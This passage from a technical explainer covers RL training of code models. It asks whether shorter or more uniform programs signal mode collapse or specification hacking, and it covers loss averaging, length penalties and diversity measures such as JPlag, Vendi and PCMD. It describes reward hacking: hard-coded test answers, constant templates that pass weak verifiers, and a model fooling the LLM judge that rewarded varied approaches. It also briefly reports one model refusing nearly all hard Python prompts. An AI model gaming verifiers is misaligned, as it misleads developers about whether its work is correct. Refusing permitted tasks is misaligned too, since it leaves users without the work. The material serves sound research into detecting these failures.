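A fall in program length can be a sign of cheating, and tracking length is easier than checking every accepted program. Templates such as `result := 0` are very short, and Tan took shrinking programs as a sign of specification hacking. But programs can also shrink because of how the trainer averages the loss, because of a penalty on length, or because the model has stopped writing unnecessary text. A developer therefore cannot tell from a length curve alone, or from a reward curve alone, whether accepted programs are correct.

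### How averaging favours short programs

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. In its original form, it also divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length. If rollout $i$ has $L_i$ tokens and $y_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, then without clipping the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

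Suppose the verifier accepts a 20-token program and a 200-token program with the same advantage. Each token of the short program then gets ten times the weight of a token in the long one. This matters most at the first token where the two programs differ. If the short one has `return` there and the long one has `best`, the update pushes towards `return` ten times as strongly, although both programs succeeded.

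The effect is the opposite for rejected programs. The update pushes the model away from the short wrong program ten times as strongly as from the long one, so its mistakes tend to get longer. Liu and colleagues identified both effects, which together can raise or lower the average length, depending on how many programs the verifier rejects and how much their lengths vary.

Two corrections are common. DAPO uses token-level averaging, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $C$, such as the maximum output length. The table compares the three rules for a group with one accepted and one rejected program of each length. The weights are positive for accepted programs and negative for rejected ones.

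| Rule | Weight per token | 20-token programs | 200-token programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $A_i/(G L_i)$ | ±0.0125 | ±0.00125 |
| Token-level averaging | $A_i/\sum_j L_j$ | ±0.0023 | ±0.0023 |
| Dr. GRPO with $C = 1{,}000$ | $(r_i-\bar r)/(GC)$ | ±0.000125 | ±0.000125 |

Only the comparison within each row matters, because changing the learning rate can make up for the overall size. Token-level averaging still gives less weight per token to groups with long outputs, whereas using a constant gives every group the same weight per token.

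Practical advice on correcting the length bias conflicts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, blames the bias on token-level averaging and recommends averaging within each output first, which is what GRPO does. Without that step, long outputs have more influence on the update, as the guide argues. But the true gradient of the expected reward also gives every token of a program the same weight, because the log-probability of a program is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The guide presents its advice as the idea behind Dr. GRPO, but Liu and colleagues made the opposite change. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), their correction increases the variance of the gradient.

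### How much the averaging matters in practice

Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics using each rule. Its answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. They also examined five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization, the older algorithm, and all five divided by length in the same way, although the algorithm's formula does not include this step. Choosing a different algorithm therefore does not guarantee that its implementation is free of the bias.

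Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately on the number game Countdown. Under GRPO, wrong answers at first got shorter and then much longer, while correct answers lengthened slightly. When they trained the model only on its correct answers, correct and wrong answers stayed about equally long. This suggests that training on wrong answers caused most of the growth. But GRPO's division by length should have made correct answers shorter, so something else was also affecting length. There were also fewer wrong answers as training went on, and those that remained may have come from harder problems that need longer answers.

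The bias should matter more when a model's answers to the same prompt differ greatly in length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared two small models. At the start of training, the standard deviation of answer length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean for the first model and 0.45 times for the second. Training with GRPO's averaging was unstable for the first model, whose wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, and stable for the second.

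The loss can also make outputs shrink. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions with images and changed only the loss function. Outputs grew under GRPO but became much shorter under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. They argue that GSPO's clipping removes more rejected outputs than accepted ones, so the preference for short accepted outputs dominates. Multiplying each output's loss by its length removes the bias. With this correction, two text-only models averaged 3,940 and 11,014 tokens per output in validation, compared with 2,611 and 6,757 under plain GSPO.

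Outputs grew longer, even under GSPO, when the training set also included harder mathematics problems. Training with GSPO on the original data shortened outputs but still raised the model's average benchmark score from 39.2 to 43.6, close to the 44.0 it reached with GRPO.

These measurements all concern written reasoning, not programs. The same formula applies to code, but its effect on a program depends on how much other text the model writes. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a program of 20 or 200 tokens, GRPO divides by 2,020 or 2,200, so the weights differ by about 9%. They differ by a factor of ten only when the model writes little besides the program.

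### Other reasons programs get shorter

Some programs are short because the verifier is weak, as on Tan's cowbell task. *SimHack* (2026) gives another example, from a LeetCode problem where the task is to find the fewest copy-all and paste steps that turn one letter into `n` letters. The model's program returns 0 if `n` is 1 and otherwise returns `n`. That is right for every prime number but wrong for 6, which takes only five steps.

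Short programs also have fewer places to go wrong, which gives them an advantage early in training. If a model makes a fatal error at each token with probability 2%, a five-token program has about a 90% chance of avoiding one, and a 100-token program about 13%. A model that is new to a language will therefore succeed first with short programs wherever the verifier accepts them, even if no term in the reward depends on length.

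Some rewards do penalise length, usually to reduce computing costs. Suppose an accepted program of $L$ tokens receives a reward of $1 - 0.002L$ and a rejected one receives 0. If a group of eight contains two accepted programs, with 50 and 150 tokens, their advantages are 2.00 and 1.43. Without the penalty, both advantages would be 1.73.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out a side effect of penalties like this one. Rejected programs earn 0 at any length, which lowers the group's mean reward. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the penalty in effect compares each accepted program's length with the average accepted length multiplied by the pass rate. In the example, that is 100 × 1/4 = 25 tokens, so even the 50-token program counts as too long.

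The length penalty has its strongest effect on tasks that the model always passes. Suppose the verifier accepts all eight programs sampled for a task, four with 50 tokens and four with 150. The group would have no effect on training without the penalty, but with it the short programs get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Halving the penalty doesn't change these advantages, because it halves both the differences in reward and the standard deviation they are divided by.

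In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of comparison deliberately. They gave extra reward for relatively short answers to mathematics problems that were very easy for the model, and its reasoning became more efficient with no overall loss of performance. The same method could do harm on a task with a weak specification. On the cowbell task, for example, rewarding shorter programs would favour `result := 0` over a real packing algorithm.

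For code, the best evidence on length penalties comes from Nohara and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with penalties of different strengths. Accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP+ was highest at an intermediate output length. That length includes the reasoning as well as the program, so the result doesn't show what program length is best. They also grouped programs by their results on test inputs. On MBPP+, programs from the same model differed more in their results for the models with the shortest outputs than for the most accurate models, so short output is not a sign of mode collapse.

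Tan's runs do not show which of these causes shortened the Dafny programs. In the run with four attempts, the length penalty began at 5,120 tokens, far above the average output, so it can hardly explain the fall. The first run's reward had no term for length, and Tan describes that run's updates as DAPO-style. If they included token-level averaging, division by length was not a cause either. Weak specifications clearly produced some of the short programs in that run, but the model may also have dropped unnecessary code from others.

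### Long cheats and short honest programs

Some cheats make programs longer. On the largest-number task, for example, a model can store the test answers in lines such as `if xs == [9, 2, 5]: return 9`, which has twice as many characters as `return max(xs)`. Each further test adds another line, so improving a test suite by adding tests can make the cheating program longer. If the model could see all the tests in a suite like MBPP+, it would need about a hundred such lines.

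*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports such tables in answers to a logic task. The model sees descriptions of trains and has to find a rule for which ones travel east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". That rule takes one line of code, but GPT-5-mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, from `train0` to `train9`. The list is shorter than the rule when there is one eastbound train, but much longer when there are ten.

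Hard-coded answers can also appear in a correct program. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 outputs from a code model trained by reinforcement learning and found signs of hacking in 60. In 56 of those, the model had hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs. Only one of the 60 passed the hidden tests, and it also contained a correct general algorithm, so the hard-coded lines only made it longer.

A correct program may also shrink because the model has learned to replace a ten-line loop with the simpler `max(xs)`. *CoRT* (2025) reports a related change in a model that runs Python while solving mathematics problems. During training, the number of code blocks per answer fell from 4.4 to about 3.5 as performance improved. In a second model, the number rose from 1.9 to about 2.7. In *ReCode* (2025), a model learned to update code for new versions of software libraries, and its outputs grew from about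 300 to 400 tokens, but that count measured its reasoning rather than its code.

Technical faults cause false alarms too. In one of Nohara and colleagues' early runs on mathematics, the trainer collected answers to 512 prompts at a time but updated the model on 32. Output length and test scores both fell. When they used 64 prompts for both steps, length rose and scores stayed stable. Another experiment trained only on the shortest half of each group of outputs. The outputs seemed to shrink early on because the program that recorded their length left out the longer half.

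### A more useful measurement

A useful measurement starts with only the code that the model added, as Tan's did. Suppose the model adds code to a 1,300-character task file, and the addition shrinks from 200 characters to 20. The whole file shrinks by 12%, while the addition shrinks by 90%. Reasoning and comments need separate counts, because a change in either can hide a change in the program. Counting programming-language tokens instead of characters prevents longer variable names from increasing the measured length.

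The next step is to separate accepted programs from rejected ones and compare the length of each with that of a reference solution to the same task. The comparison needs to be made task by task because the average length of accepted programs can rise just because the model has started to solve harder tasks. A reference solution also shows roughly how much code a legitimate solution needs, which the training records don't include.

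Here is an invented example. A model trains on an easy task, whose reference solution has 25 tokens, and a hard one, whose reference has 100. The hard task has a weak specification that accepts a constant. Before training, the model's programs average 120 tokens. Two training runs, one honest and one hacked, both bring this down to 60. At the end, ten programs per task from each run look like this:

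| Task | Verdict | Honest run | Hacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (reference: 25 tokens) | Accepted | 8 programs, average 30 tokens | 2 programs, average 90 tokens |
| Easy | Rejected | 2 programs, average 45 tokens | 8 programs, average 115 tokens |
| Hard (reference: 100 tokens) | Accepted | 4 programs, average 90 tokens | 10 programs, average 10 tokens |
| Hard | Rejected | 6 programs, average 85 tokens | None |
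| Both | All | 20 programs, average 60 tokens | 20 programs, average 60 tokens |

The average length and the pass rate, 12 out of 20, are the same in both runs. In the honest run, accepted programs are about as long as the reference solutions. In the hacked run, the model still writes long programs for the easy task and mostly fails, while every program for the hard task passes and is a tenth as long as the reference solution. Their length makes those ten programs the ones to read first, but it doesn't prove cheating, because they might contain a clever shortcut that the reference's author missed.

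This comparison does not detect cheats that are about as long as an honest solution. On Tan's farm task, calling the helper and writing out the formula each take one line. On the largest-number task, `return xs[0]` is only two characters shorter than `return max(xs)`.

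## How can similarity between programs reveal collapse?

To find repetition, a developer has to compare the programs themselves and not just their lengths, because programs of equal length can be identical or different. The result depends on which programs the developer compares and on what counts as similar.

### Which programs to compare

Comparing several samples that one checkpoint generates for a prompt shows whether the policy has collapsed on that prompt. Comparing outputs for the same prompt across successive checkpoints shows when the model's answer stopped changing, as Tan's similarity curve did for Dafny programs. The second comparison is a poor measure of variety, though, because a policy that always splits its probability evenly between ten programs will usually give a different sample from one checkpoint to the next, even if training has not changed it.

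Neither comparison can find a template that the model reuses for many tasks. Suppose one model answers every prompt with `return 0`, while another always answers a given prompt with the same correct program. Each model's samples for any one prompt are identical, so the difference appears only when we compare outputs for different prompts.

Mutual information captures this difference. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the program, it is

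$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The first term is the entropy of the programs pooled over all prompts, and the second is the average entropy for a single prompt. With four equally common prompts, the model that writes a different program for each prompt has a mutual information of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and the model that always writes `return 0` has zero. A model that chooses at random between `return 0` and `return 1` also has zero, although its samples for each prompt vary.

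*RAGEN-2* (2026) uses mutual information to study the reasoning of AI agents, and calls reasoning that no longer depends on the prompt "template collapse". Mutual information can't be computed exactly for long texts, so the method estimates it by comparing how probable each sampled text is given its own prompt and given the other prompts in the batch. If the two probabilities are about equal, the text does not depend on the prompt. Developers could do the same with programs, but they would first have to remove the function names and signatures that come with each task, because these would make even `return 0` look specific to its prompt.

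### From matching text to matching structure

Here are three correct programs for the largest-number task:

```
def largest(xs):              # program A
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best

def largest(numbers):         # program B
    result = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > result:
            result = n
    return result

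def largest(xs):              # program C
    for x in xs:
        if all(x >= y for y in xs):
            return x
```

Program B is program A with its variables renamed. Program C uses a different algorithm, which looks for an item at least as large as every other item. A good measure of repetition should rate A and B as far more similar than A and C.

Character similarity, which Tan used, does badly at this because renaming a variable changes the text. Measures that count n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive tokens) have the same problem. The table gives the share of tokens or runs that each pair of programs has in common, excluding comments. The share is twice the number of matches divided by the total number in both programs.

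| What we compare | A and B (renamed) | A and C (different algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 63% | 65% |
| Runs of four tokens | 4% | 26% |
| Runs of four tokens, with one symbol for all variables | 100% | 26% |
| Outputs on valid inputs | Identical | Identical |

The first two rows put the pairs in the wrong order. Longer runs of tokens make the mistake worse, because almost every run of four tokens in program A contains a variable name. Replacing all variable names with one symbol corrects the order. The last row cannot separate the pairs, because all three programs do the task.

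The same mistake occurs with model-written programs. Le Bronnec and colleagues compared solutions to a task from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Two solutions with the same structure but different variable names had a single-token overlap of 0.45, while two with different structures had 0.56. JPlag, a tool universities use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments, gave the first pair a similarity of 1.00 and the second 0.68.

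JPlag converts each program into a sequence of structural elements, such as assignments and the starts of loops, ignoring names, comments and layout. It then looks for long runs of elements that two programs share. Le Bronnec and colleagues define the JPlag diversity of a set of programs as one minus the average similarity over all pairs. JPlag can give a low similarity score to two programs that use the same algorithm but arrange it differently. It can also give a high score to two programs that do different things. For example, changing `>` to `<` in program A makes it return the smallest number but barely alters its structure.

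### Measuring spread with embeddings

Another approach uses a neural network to turn each program into a vector, called an embedding, and measures how widely the vectors spread. The usual summary is the Vendi score. For $n$ programs, it starts from an $n \times n$ matrix of the cosine similarities between their embeddings. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of that matrix after dividing it by $n$, then

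$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the programs have the same embedding, to $n$, the number of programs, when every pair has a similarity of 0. Two programs with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 1.22, so they count as slightly more than one program.

*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) used this score to compare 24 models with human programmers on 1,000 contest problems. Human solutions, typically about 25 per problem, had an average Vendi score of 14.27. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the model with the most varied solutions, scored 4.84 with 50 samples per problem. Raising the temperature, or repeatedly asking the model for a solution unlike its earlier ones, brought models up to about 70% of the human score. Pooling samples from all 24 models increased variety less than using a good prompting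 strategy with one model, because the models tended to choose the same popular approach.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the human solutions came from many different people. The embedding is also an imperfect measure of whether algorithms differ. Jangra and Muresan trained it on judgments by language models, and it ranked a pair with different algorithms as less similar than a pair with the same algorithm about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark's reference pairs do not all differ, even though several filters had selected them for their different algorithms. When another model labelled the data structures and techniques in each solution, 675 of the 7,623 pairs received identical labels.

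### Comparing what programs do

Programs can be compared by running them and checking whether their outputs match, which avoids having to compare their text or structure. This can't reveal collapse on the largest-number task, because every correct program gives the same outputs, but it works for tasks that allow many answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 such tasks for *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. Each task specifies only the form of the input, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and lets the model decide what to compute. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and treated two valid programs as the same if all their outputs matched.

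By this measure, the models tuned with reinforcement learning were no less varied than the others, although their programs varied less in wording and syntax. Tuning made the valid programs more alike, but the tuned models wrote many more of them, which offset the loss of variety. One of the formulas that Shypula and colleagues use also counts a valid and an invalid program as different, so a model that writes the same working program half the time and invalid programs the other half would score about 0.5 out of 1. Comparing only the programs that the verifier accepts is a safer way to detect mode collapse.

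### What training does to JPlag diversity

To test how the choice of reward affects repetition, Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on MBPP and, separately, on two sets of harder competition problems, CodeContests and TACO. They drew 200 programs for every test prompt and compared each trained model with the model it started from. With 915 test prompts and three models, this gave 2,745 comparisons for each training method.

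The simplest method rewards each correct program separately. The other two aim to raise pass@k. In its basic form, a pass@k objective gives a rollout credit only if the group would have had no success without it:

$$A_i = \max_j r_j - \max_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

If only one rollout in a group succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1. If two succeed, neither gets any credit, because removing one still leaves the other. A program that the model already writes several times per group therefore gets no further reinforcement. PKPO refines this idea by averaging the effect of removing a rollout over many subsets of a larger group.

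| Training | JPlag diversity fell | JPlag diversity rose | Mean change in diversity | Mean change in pass@1 | Mean change in pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.2% | 36.1% | −0.046 | +9.5 points | +10.6 points |
| Pass@k objective | 32.4% | 66.9% | +0.123 | +4.5 points | +12.4 points |
| PKPO | 38.9% | 60.0% | +0.083 | +7.2 points | +15.5 points |

Correctness-only training usually made programs more alike, but the average change was small on a scale from 0 to 1, and programs became less alike in more than a third of the comparisons. The change also doesn't measure how much variety the model lost among correct programs, because the comparison includes wrong programs and training reduces their number. The feedback loop that favours common programs may have contributed to the change, but this evidence for it is modest.

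The pass@k objectives more clearly made programs less alike, without explicitly rewarding variety. They also raised pass@1 less than correctness-only training did. The change in diversity can depend on the measure used, as PKPO raised the average JPlag diversity but slightly lowered the average Vendi score.

### Rewarding programs for being different

Le Bronnec and colleagues then added JPlag diversity to the reward. Each rollout receives its usual credit for correctness, plus a weighted bonus or penalty equal to the group's diversity minus what it would be without that rollout. Suppose a group contains three copies of one program and a fourth program whose similarity to each copy is 0.2. Three of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and three have 0.2, so the average similarity is 0.6 and the group's diversity is 0.4. Removing the fourth program would lower diversity to 0, so that program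 earns a bonus of 0.4 before weighting. Removing one of the copies would raise diversity to 0.53, so each copy receives a penalty of 0.13.

For each benchmark, the table compares pass@1 after training with a correctness reward alone and after training with the added diversity reward. The differences are therefore gains over ordinary RLVR, not over the untrained model.

| Model | MBPP, correctness only | MBPP, diversity added | CodeContests, correctness only | CodeContests, diversity added | TACO, correctness only | TACO, diversity added |
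|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 93.2 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 90.0 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 30.3 |
| Olmo3-7B | 64.8 | 71.6 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 26.0 |

The gains on MBPP are surprisingly large given that the reward doesn't measure correctness. For Qwen3-8B, pass@10 also rose from 88.0% to 98.5%, and JPlag diversity from 0.305 to 0.927. On the contest problems, the gains in pass@1 were small or absent. Five repeated runs with Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Average pass@1 on MBPP was 89.8%, compared with 72.3% for correctness-only training, though it varied a lot between runs. On TACO, it was 26.5% compared with 25.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Pass@100 on TACO improved more clearly, from 51.2% to 59.0%.

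One possible explanation for the MBPP result is that the diversity reward leads the model to try new programs when ordinary training provides no learning signal. If every rollout in a group passes, or every rollout fails, the test results are identical, but the programs can still be more or less alike, so the diversity reward can still distinguish them. But MBPP's test suites are small, so some of the extra successes could be false positives. Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that their method may exploit incomplete tests. They checked that the programs had not become longer, which rules out simple padding.

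Other ways of encouraging variety worked less well. In shorter experiments with Qwen3-4B on MBPP, correctness-only training reached a pass@1 of 75.1%. Adding a reward for using different tokens raised this to 86.5%, whereas an entropy bonus gave 74.3% and a reward based on the Vendi score gave 76.3%. The Vendi reward did not raise the Vendi score. Sampling from the ordinary trained model at a higher temperature made its programs somewhat more varied but lowered pass@1. When the researchers trained with only the diversity reward, the programs quickly became more varied but almost stopped working.

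### Measuring diversity among correct solutions

If a verifier can also identify which solution mode each correct answer belongs to, measuring variety becomes much simpler. Let $q_c$ be the share of correct answers that belong to mode $c$. The chance that two correct answers, sampled independently, belong to different modes is

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2.$$

Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), a term from *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026), is the probability that two correct answers drawn independently belong to different modes. For two modes with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$. For two modes with equal shares, it is 0.5. If all correct answers belong to one mode, it is zero.

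Counting pairs of sampled programs gives an estimate of the probability that two accepted programs come from different modes. Suppose the verifier accepts six programs, four from one mode and one each from two others. Six of the fifteen possible pairs share a mode, so the estimate is $1 - 6/15 = 0.6$. Putting the observed shares $p_i$ into the formula $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ would give only 0.5, because it also pairs each program with itself.

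Counting distinct correct solutions is less reliable because the count rises with accuracy. Suppose one policy is correct 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two modes. Eight samples from it contain 0.67 distinct correct solutions on average. Eight samples from a policy that is always correct but splits its answers 90–10 contain 1.57, even though its correct answers are much more concentrated. PCMD is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.18 for the second.

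The shares also give an effective number of modes, which is easier to interpret. The most common version is $\exp(H)$, where $H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$ is the entropy of the shares. It is exactly 2 for an even split between two modes and 1.38 for a 90–10 split. Another version, $1/\sum_c q_c^2$, gives 2 and 1.22 for the same splits. It is lower for the uneven split because it gives less weight to rare modes. The Vendi score extends $\exp(H)$ to programs that are partly alike, and it equals $\exp(H)$ when any two programs are either identical or completely different.

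An effective number is hard to interpret without knowing how a mode is defined. Le Bronnec and colleagues also grouped programs into clusters by linking any two with a JPlag similarity above 0.7, and calculated $\exp(H)$ for the clusters. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the diversity reward raised the effective number of clusters from 19 to 91 out of 200 samples and the Vendi score from 1.24 to 2.71. The output would therefore count as dozens of different programs by the cluster measure but fewer than three by the Vendi score.

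### What counts as a mode in ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark whose verifier reports both whether an answer is correct and which mode it belongs to. It has five kinds of task. The model colours a graph, reaches a target number by arithmetic, writes a short Python function, solves an equation by choosing steps from a menu, or picks ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits. In the arithmetic and equation tasks, different modes are different routes to the answer. In the others, they are different answers.

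The Python tasks ask for a function that returns a divisor of each of four given numbers, other than 1 and the number itself. For 18, 82, 91 and 93, a model might write:

```
lambda n: 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 if n % 3 == 0 else 7
```

This returns 2, 2, 7 and 3, and that list of four divisors is the function's mode. The four numbers have 4, 2, 2 and 2 suitable divisors, so there are 32 possible modes. Replacing the final 7 with 13 gives a new mode, because 13 also divides 91, although the code is otherwise unchanged. But the following function belongs to the same mode as the original, even though it works by recognising two of the inputs:

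```
lambda n: 7 if n == 91 else 3 if n == 93 else 2
```

ModeBench's rule is almost the opposite of JPlag's. ModeBench counts different answers regardless of how the program finds them, so a fall in the number of Python modes does not mean that the model uses fewer algorithms.

### Narrower answers after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of task with three methods: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a variant that gives successes more weight when they are rare. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest change was on the Python tasks. The starting model solved 73 of the 128 test prompts in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO this number fell to as low as 22.

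This is stronger evidence of mode collapse than the JPlag study, because PCMD considers only correct answers. Taking more samples or changing the sampling temperature recovered little of the lost variety. For a smaller model, going from 8 to 32 samples per prompt changed PCMD by at most 0.01, and PCMD never rose above 0.021 at temperatures between 0.5 and 2 in any task where the researchers could measure it.

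They also tested seven large models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The models solved almost every problem but gave few different solutions. Average PCMD ranged from 0.142 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.320 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, equivalent to 1.17 and 1.47 modes. These averages leave out the two harder Python levels, where Claude Opus 5 refused nearly every prompt. On the hardest graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, and 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical colourings. If the model had chosen evenly among the possible colourings, about 19% of pairs would have matched.

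With 512 samples per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of only 1.34 different solutions to the hardest Python tasks, out of about 355. This low diversity is not necessarily a fault, since a programmer who always returned the smallest suitable divisor would also have only one mode. The results also don't show that RLVR caused the concentration, because the researchers could not test these models before RLVR.

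Some of the concentration came from the prompts. The equation tasks included advice about which steps to take first. When the researchers removed this advice, the number of different solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by almost 0.9. Combining models also increased variety. For every pair of models, four answers from each contained more different solutions than eight answers from a single model did on average.

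### Replaying one example of each mode

To prevent the narrowing, d'Aliberti and colleagues save the first correct answer that the model finds in each mode and keep training on it. Each prompt has its own buffer with room for 16 modes. At every update, the trainer picks one buffer and works out $\ell_c$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the saved answer for mode $c$. If the buffer holds $m$ answers, the trainer adds the loss

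$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_m}{m}.$$

Minimising this loss makes every saved answer more probable. The model trains as much on a mode it found once as on one it found a hundred times, and it keeps training on a mode after it has stopped sampling it. This breaks the feedback loop in which a rare solution receives less and less reinforcement.

The researchers added replay to Dr. GRPO and MaxRL and compared each method with and without it. The table gives the average gains across the five kinds of task. The PCMD averages exclude any task with too few correct answers.

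| Model | Dr. GRPO: gain in pass@8 | Dr. GRPO: gain in PCMD | MaxRL: gain in pass@8 | MaxRL: gain in PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7 points | 0.294 | 30.7 points | 0.300 |
| Falcon3-1B | 44.2 points | 0.271 | 13.3 points | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 points | 0.134 | 15.4 points | 0.088 |

Replay increased running time by only about 1% in the runs where it was measured. Giving ordinary training 50% more rollouts did not produce gains similar to those from replay.

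Much of the gain in accuracy and variety came from practising old successes. When each buffer could hold only one answer, average pass@8 for the smallest model rose from 44.4% to 70.7%, and PCMD rose from 0.004 to 0.218. Full buffers raised them further, to 79.6% and 0.372. In another test with full buffers, the model practised each mode in proportion to how often it had found it. Practising all modes equally gave about 0.3 more distinct solutions per prompt than this, but made no clear difference to accuracy.

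A KL penalty, which preserves the starting model's variety, did better than replay on the snack tasks, where the starting model was already very varied. A strong penalty gave slightly higher accuracy than replay and kept PCMD at 0.931, compared with 0.557 for replay. On the equation tasks, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 20.7%, while replay reached 81.6%.

The preserved variety helped when a task changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four correct answers to a problem, then removed one option, such as a colour or a divisor, and checked whether any of the four still worked. Adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised the chance that at least one did by 19.7 percentage points on the graph tasks and 7.7 on the Python tasks, but by only 0.1 on the equation tasks.

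The evidence for ordinary programming is much weaker. On the Python tasks, much of the improvement depends on how finely the verifier distinguishes modes. At the second difficulty level, adding replay to Dr. GRPO produced 0.43 more distinct solutions per prompt. When the researchers counted the two divisors in a pair, such as 7 and 13 for 91, as one solution, the gain fell to 0.08. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter code model on eight problems from the contest site Codeforces. With replay, the share of rollouts that passed the verifier rose by 1.4 percentage points, a small gain in accuracy that doesn't show the programs became more varied.

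### Different wording, same approach

For most programming tasks no verifier can identify the mode, so developers rely on measures of diversity in text or structure, which can rise while the variety of approaches falls. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Measures based on n-grams and embeddings often did not match their judgments. Solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions, whatever their approach, and this hides real differences. Small changes in wording or notation can also make two solutions that use the same approach look further apart than two that use different ones.

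Lee and colleagues then used a language model to sort solutions by approach. Its judgements matched the human labels for 85% of pairs. On average, 16 correct solutions from a three-billion-parameter model covered 2.30 approaches before training and 1.79 after GRPO. A method that also rewarded varied text kept its measure of textual variety high, but the average number of approaches fell to 1.52. About 81% of the increase in textual variety late in training came from solutions that used the same approach.

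Rewarding variety of approach directly did not work either. When a second language model judged the approaches during training and rewarded rare ones, the number of approaches it counted fell by 18%, while an independent judge counted a fall of 38%. The model being trained had apparently learned to write solutions that looked different to the judge that set the reward. A diversity reward for code could fail in a similar way, for example if unused statements made JPlag rate two copies of a program as different, but nobody has yet repeated this experiment with programs.

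Entropy can fall sharply without showing what kind of variety the model lost. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two models on mathematics with six methods. One method drove average next-token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the smaller model still solved 61.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, up from 48.6% before training. To measure variety more directly, they grouped valid solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of modes, $\exp(H)$. After training, the models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of their initial number.

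Those percentages are hard to interpret without the starting number of effective modes, even though they suggest only mild narrowing. A model that goes from 1.2 effective modes to one retains 83% of its starting number but has lost all its variety.

### Repetition of right and wrong programs

None of these measures shows whether a repeated program is correct. Even PCMD, which uses the verifier's verdicts, counts a wrong program as correct if the verifier accepts it. If several cheats pass, rewarding diversity would favour a varied set of them. A replay buffer would also store each cheat that has its own mode, and the model would train on it as often as on the correct solutions.

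ModeBench's Python tasks seem to show both useful and harmful repetition. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B five times with Dr. GRPO, the model from each run repeated a single answer across all eight samples for a prompt. One run solved all 128 test prompts, and another solved 22 (17.2%). The five runs averaged 33.8%, which fits one run at 100% and four at 17.2%. Sixteen runs with different training settings also ended between 17.2% and 17.4%.

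So many nearly identical scores suggest that these runs reused one weak program for every prompt, although only a comparison across prompts could confirm it. For example, `lambda n: 2` passes whenever all four numbers are even. The run that scored 100% could also have used a single program:

```
lambda n: 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 if n % 3 == 0 else 5 if n % 5 == 0 else 7
```

The numbers at this level go up to 96, and every one that has a suitable divisor is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This function is therefore correct for every prompt, whereas `lambda n: 2` fails on any prompt with an odd number. A model that writes only the first function, or only the second, has a PCMD of zero and zero mutual information between its prompts and its programs.

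## What separates a passing template from genuine program synthesis?

A model that writes the same program for every prompt may have found a general solution or a cheat. Length and similarity are not enough to tell which without a standard for what counts as solving the task. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, were debating such standards long before language models could write code.

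### Two definitions of synthesis

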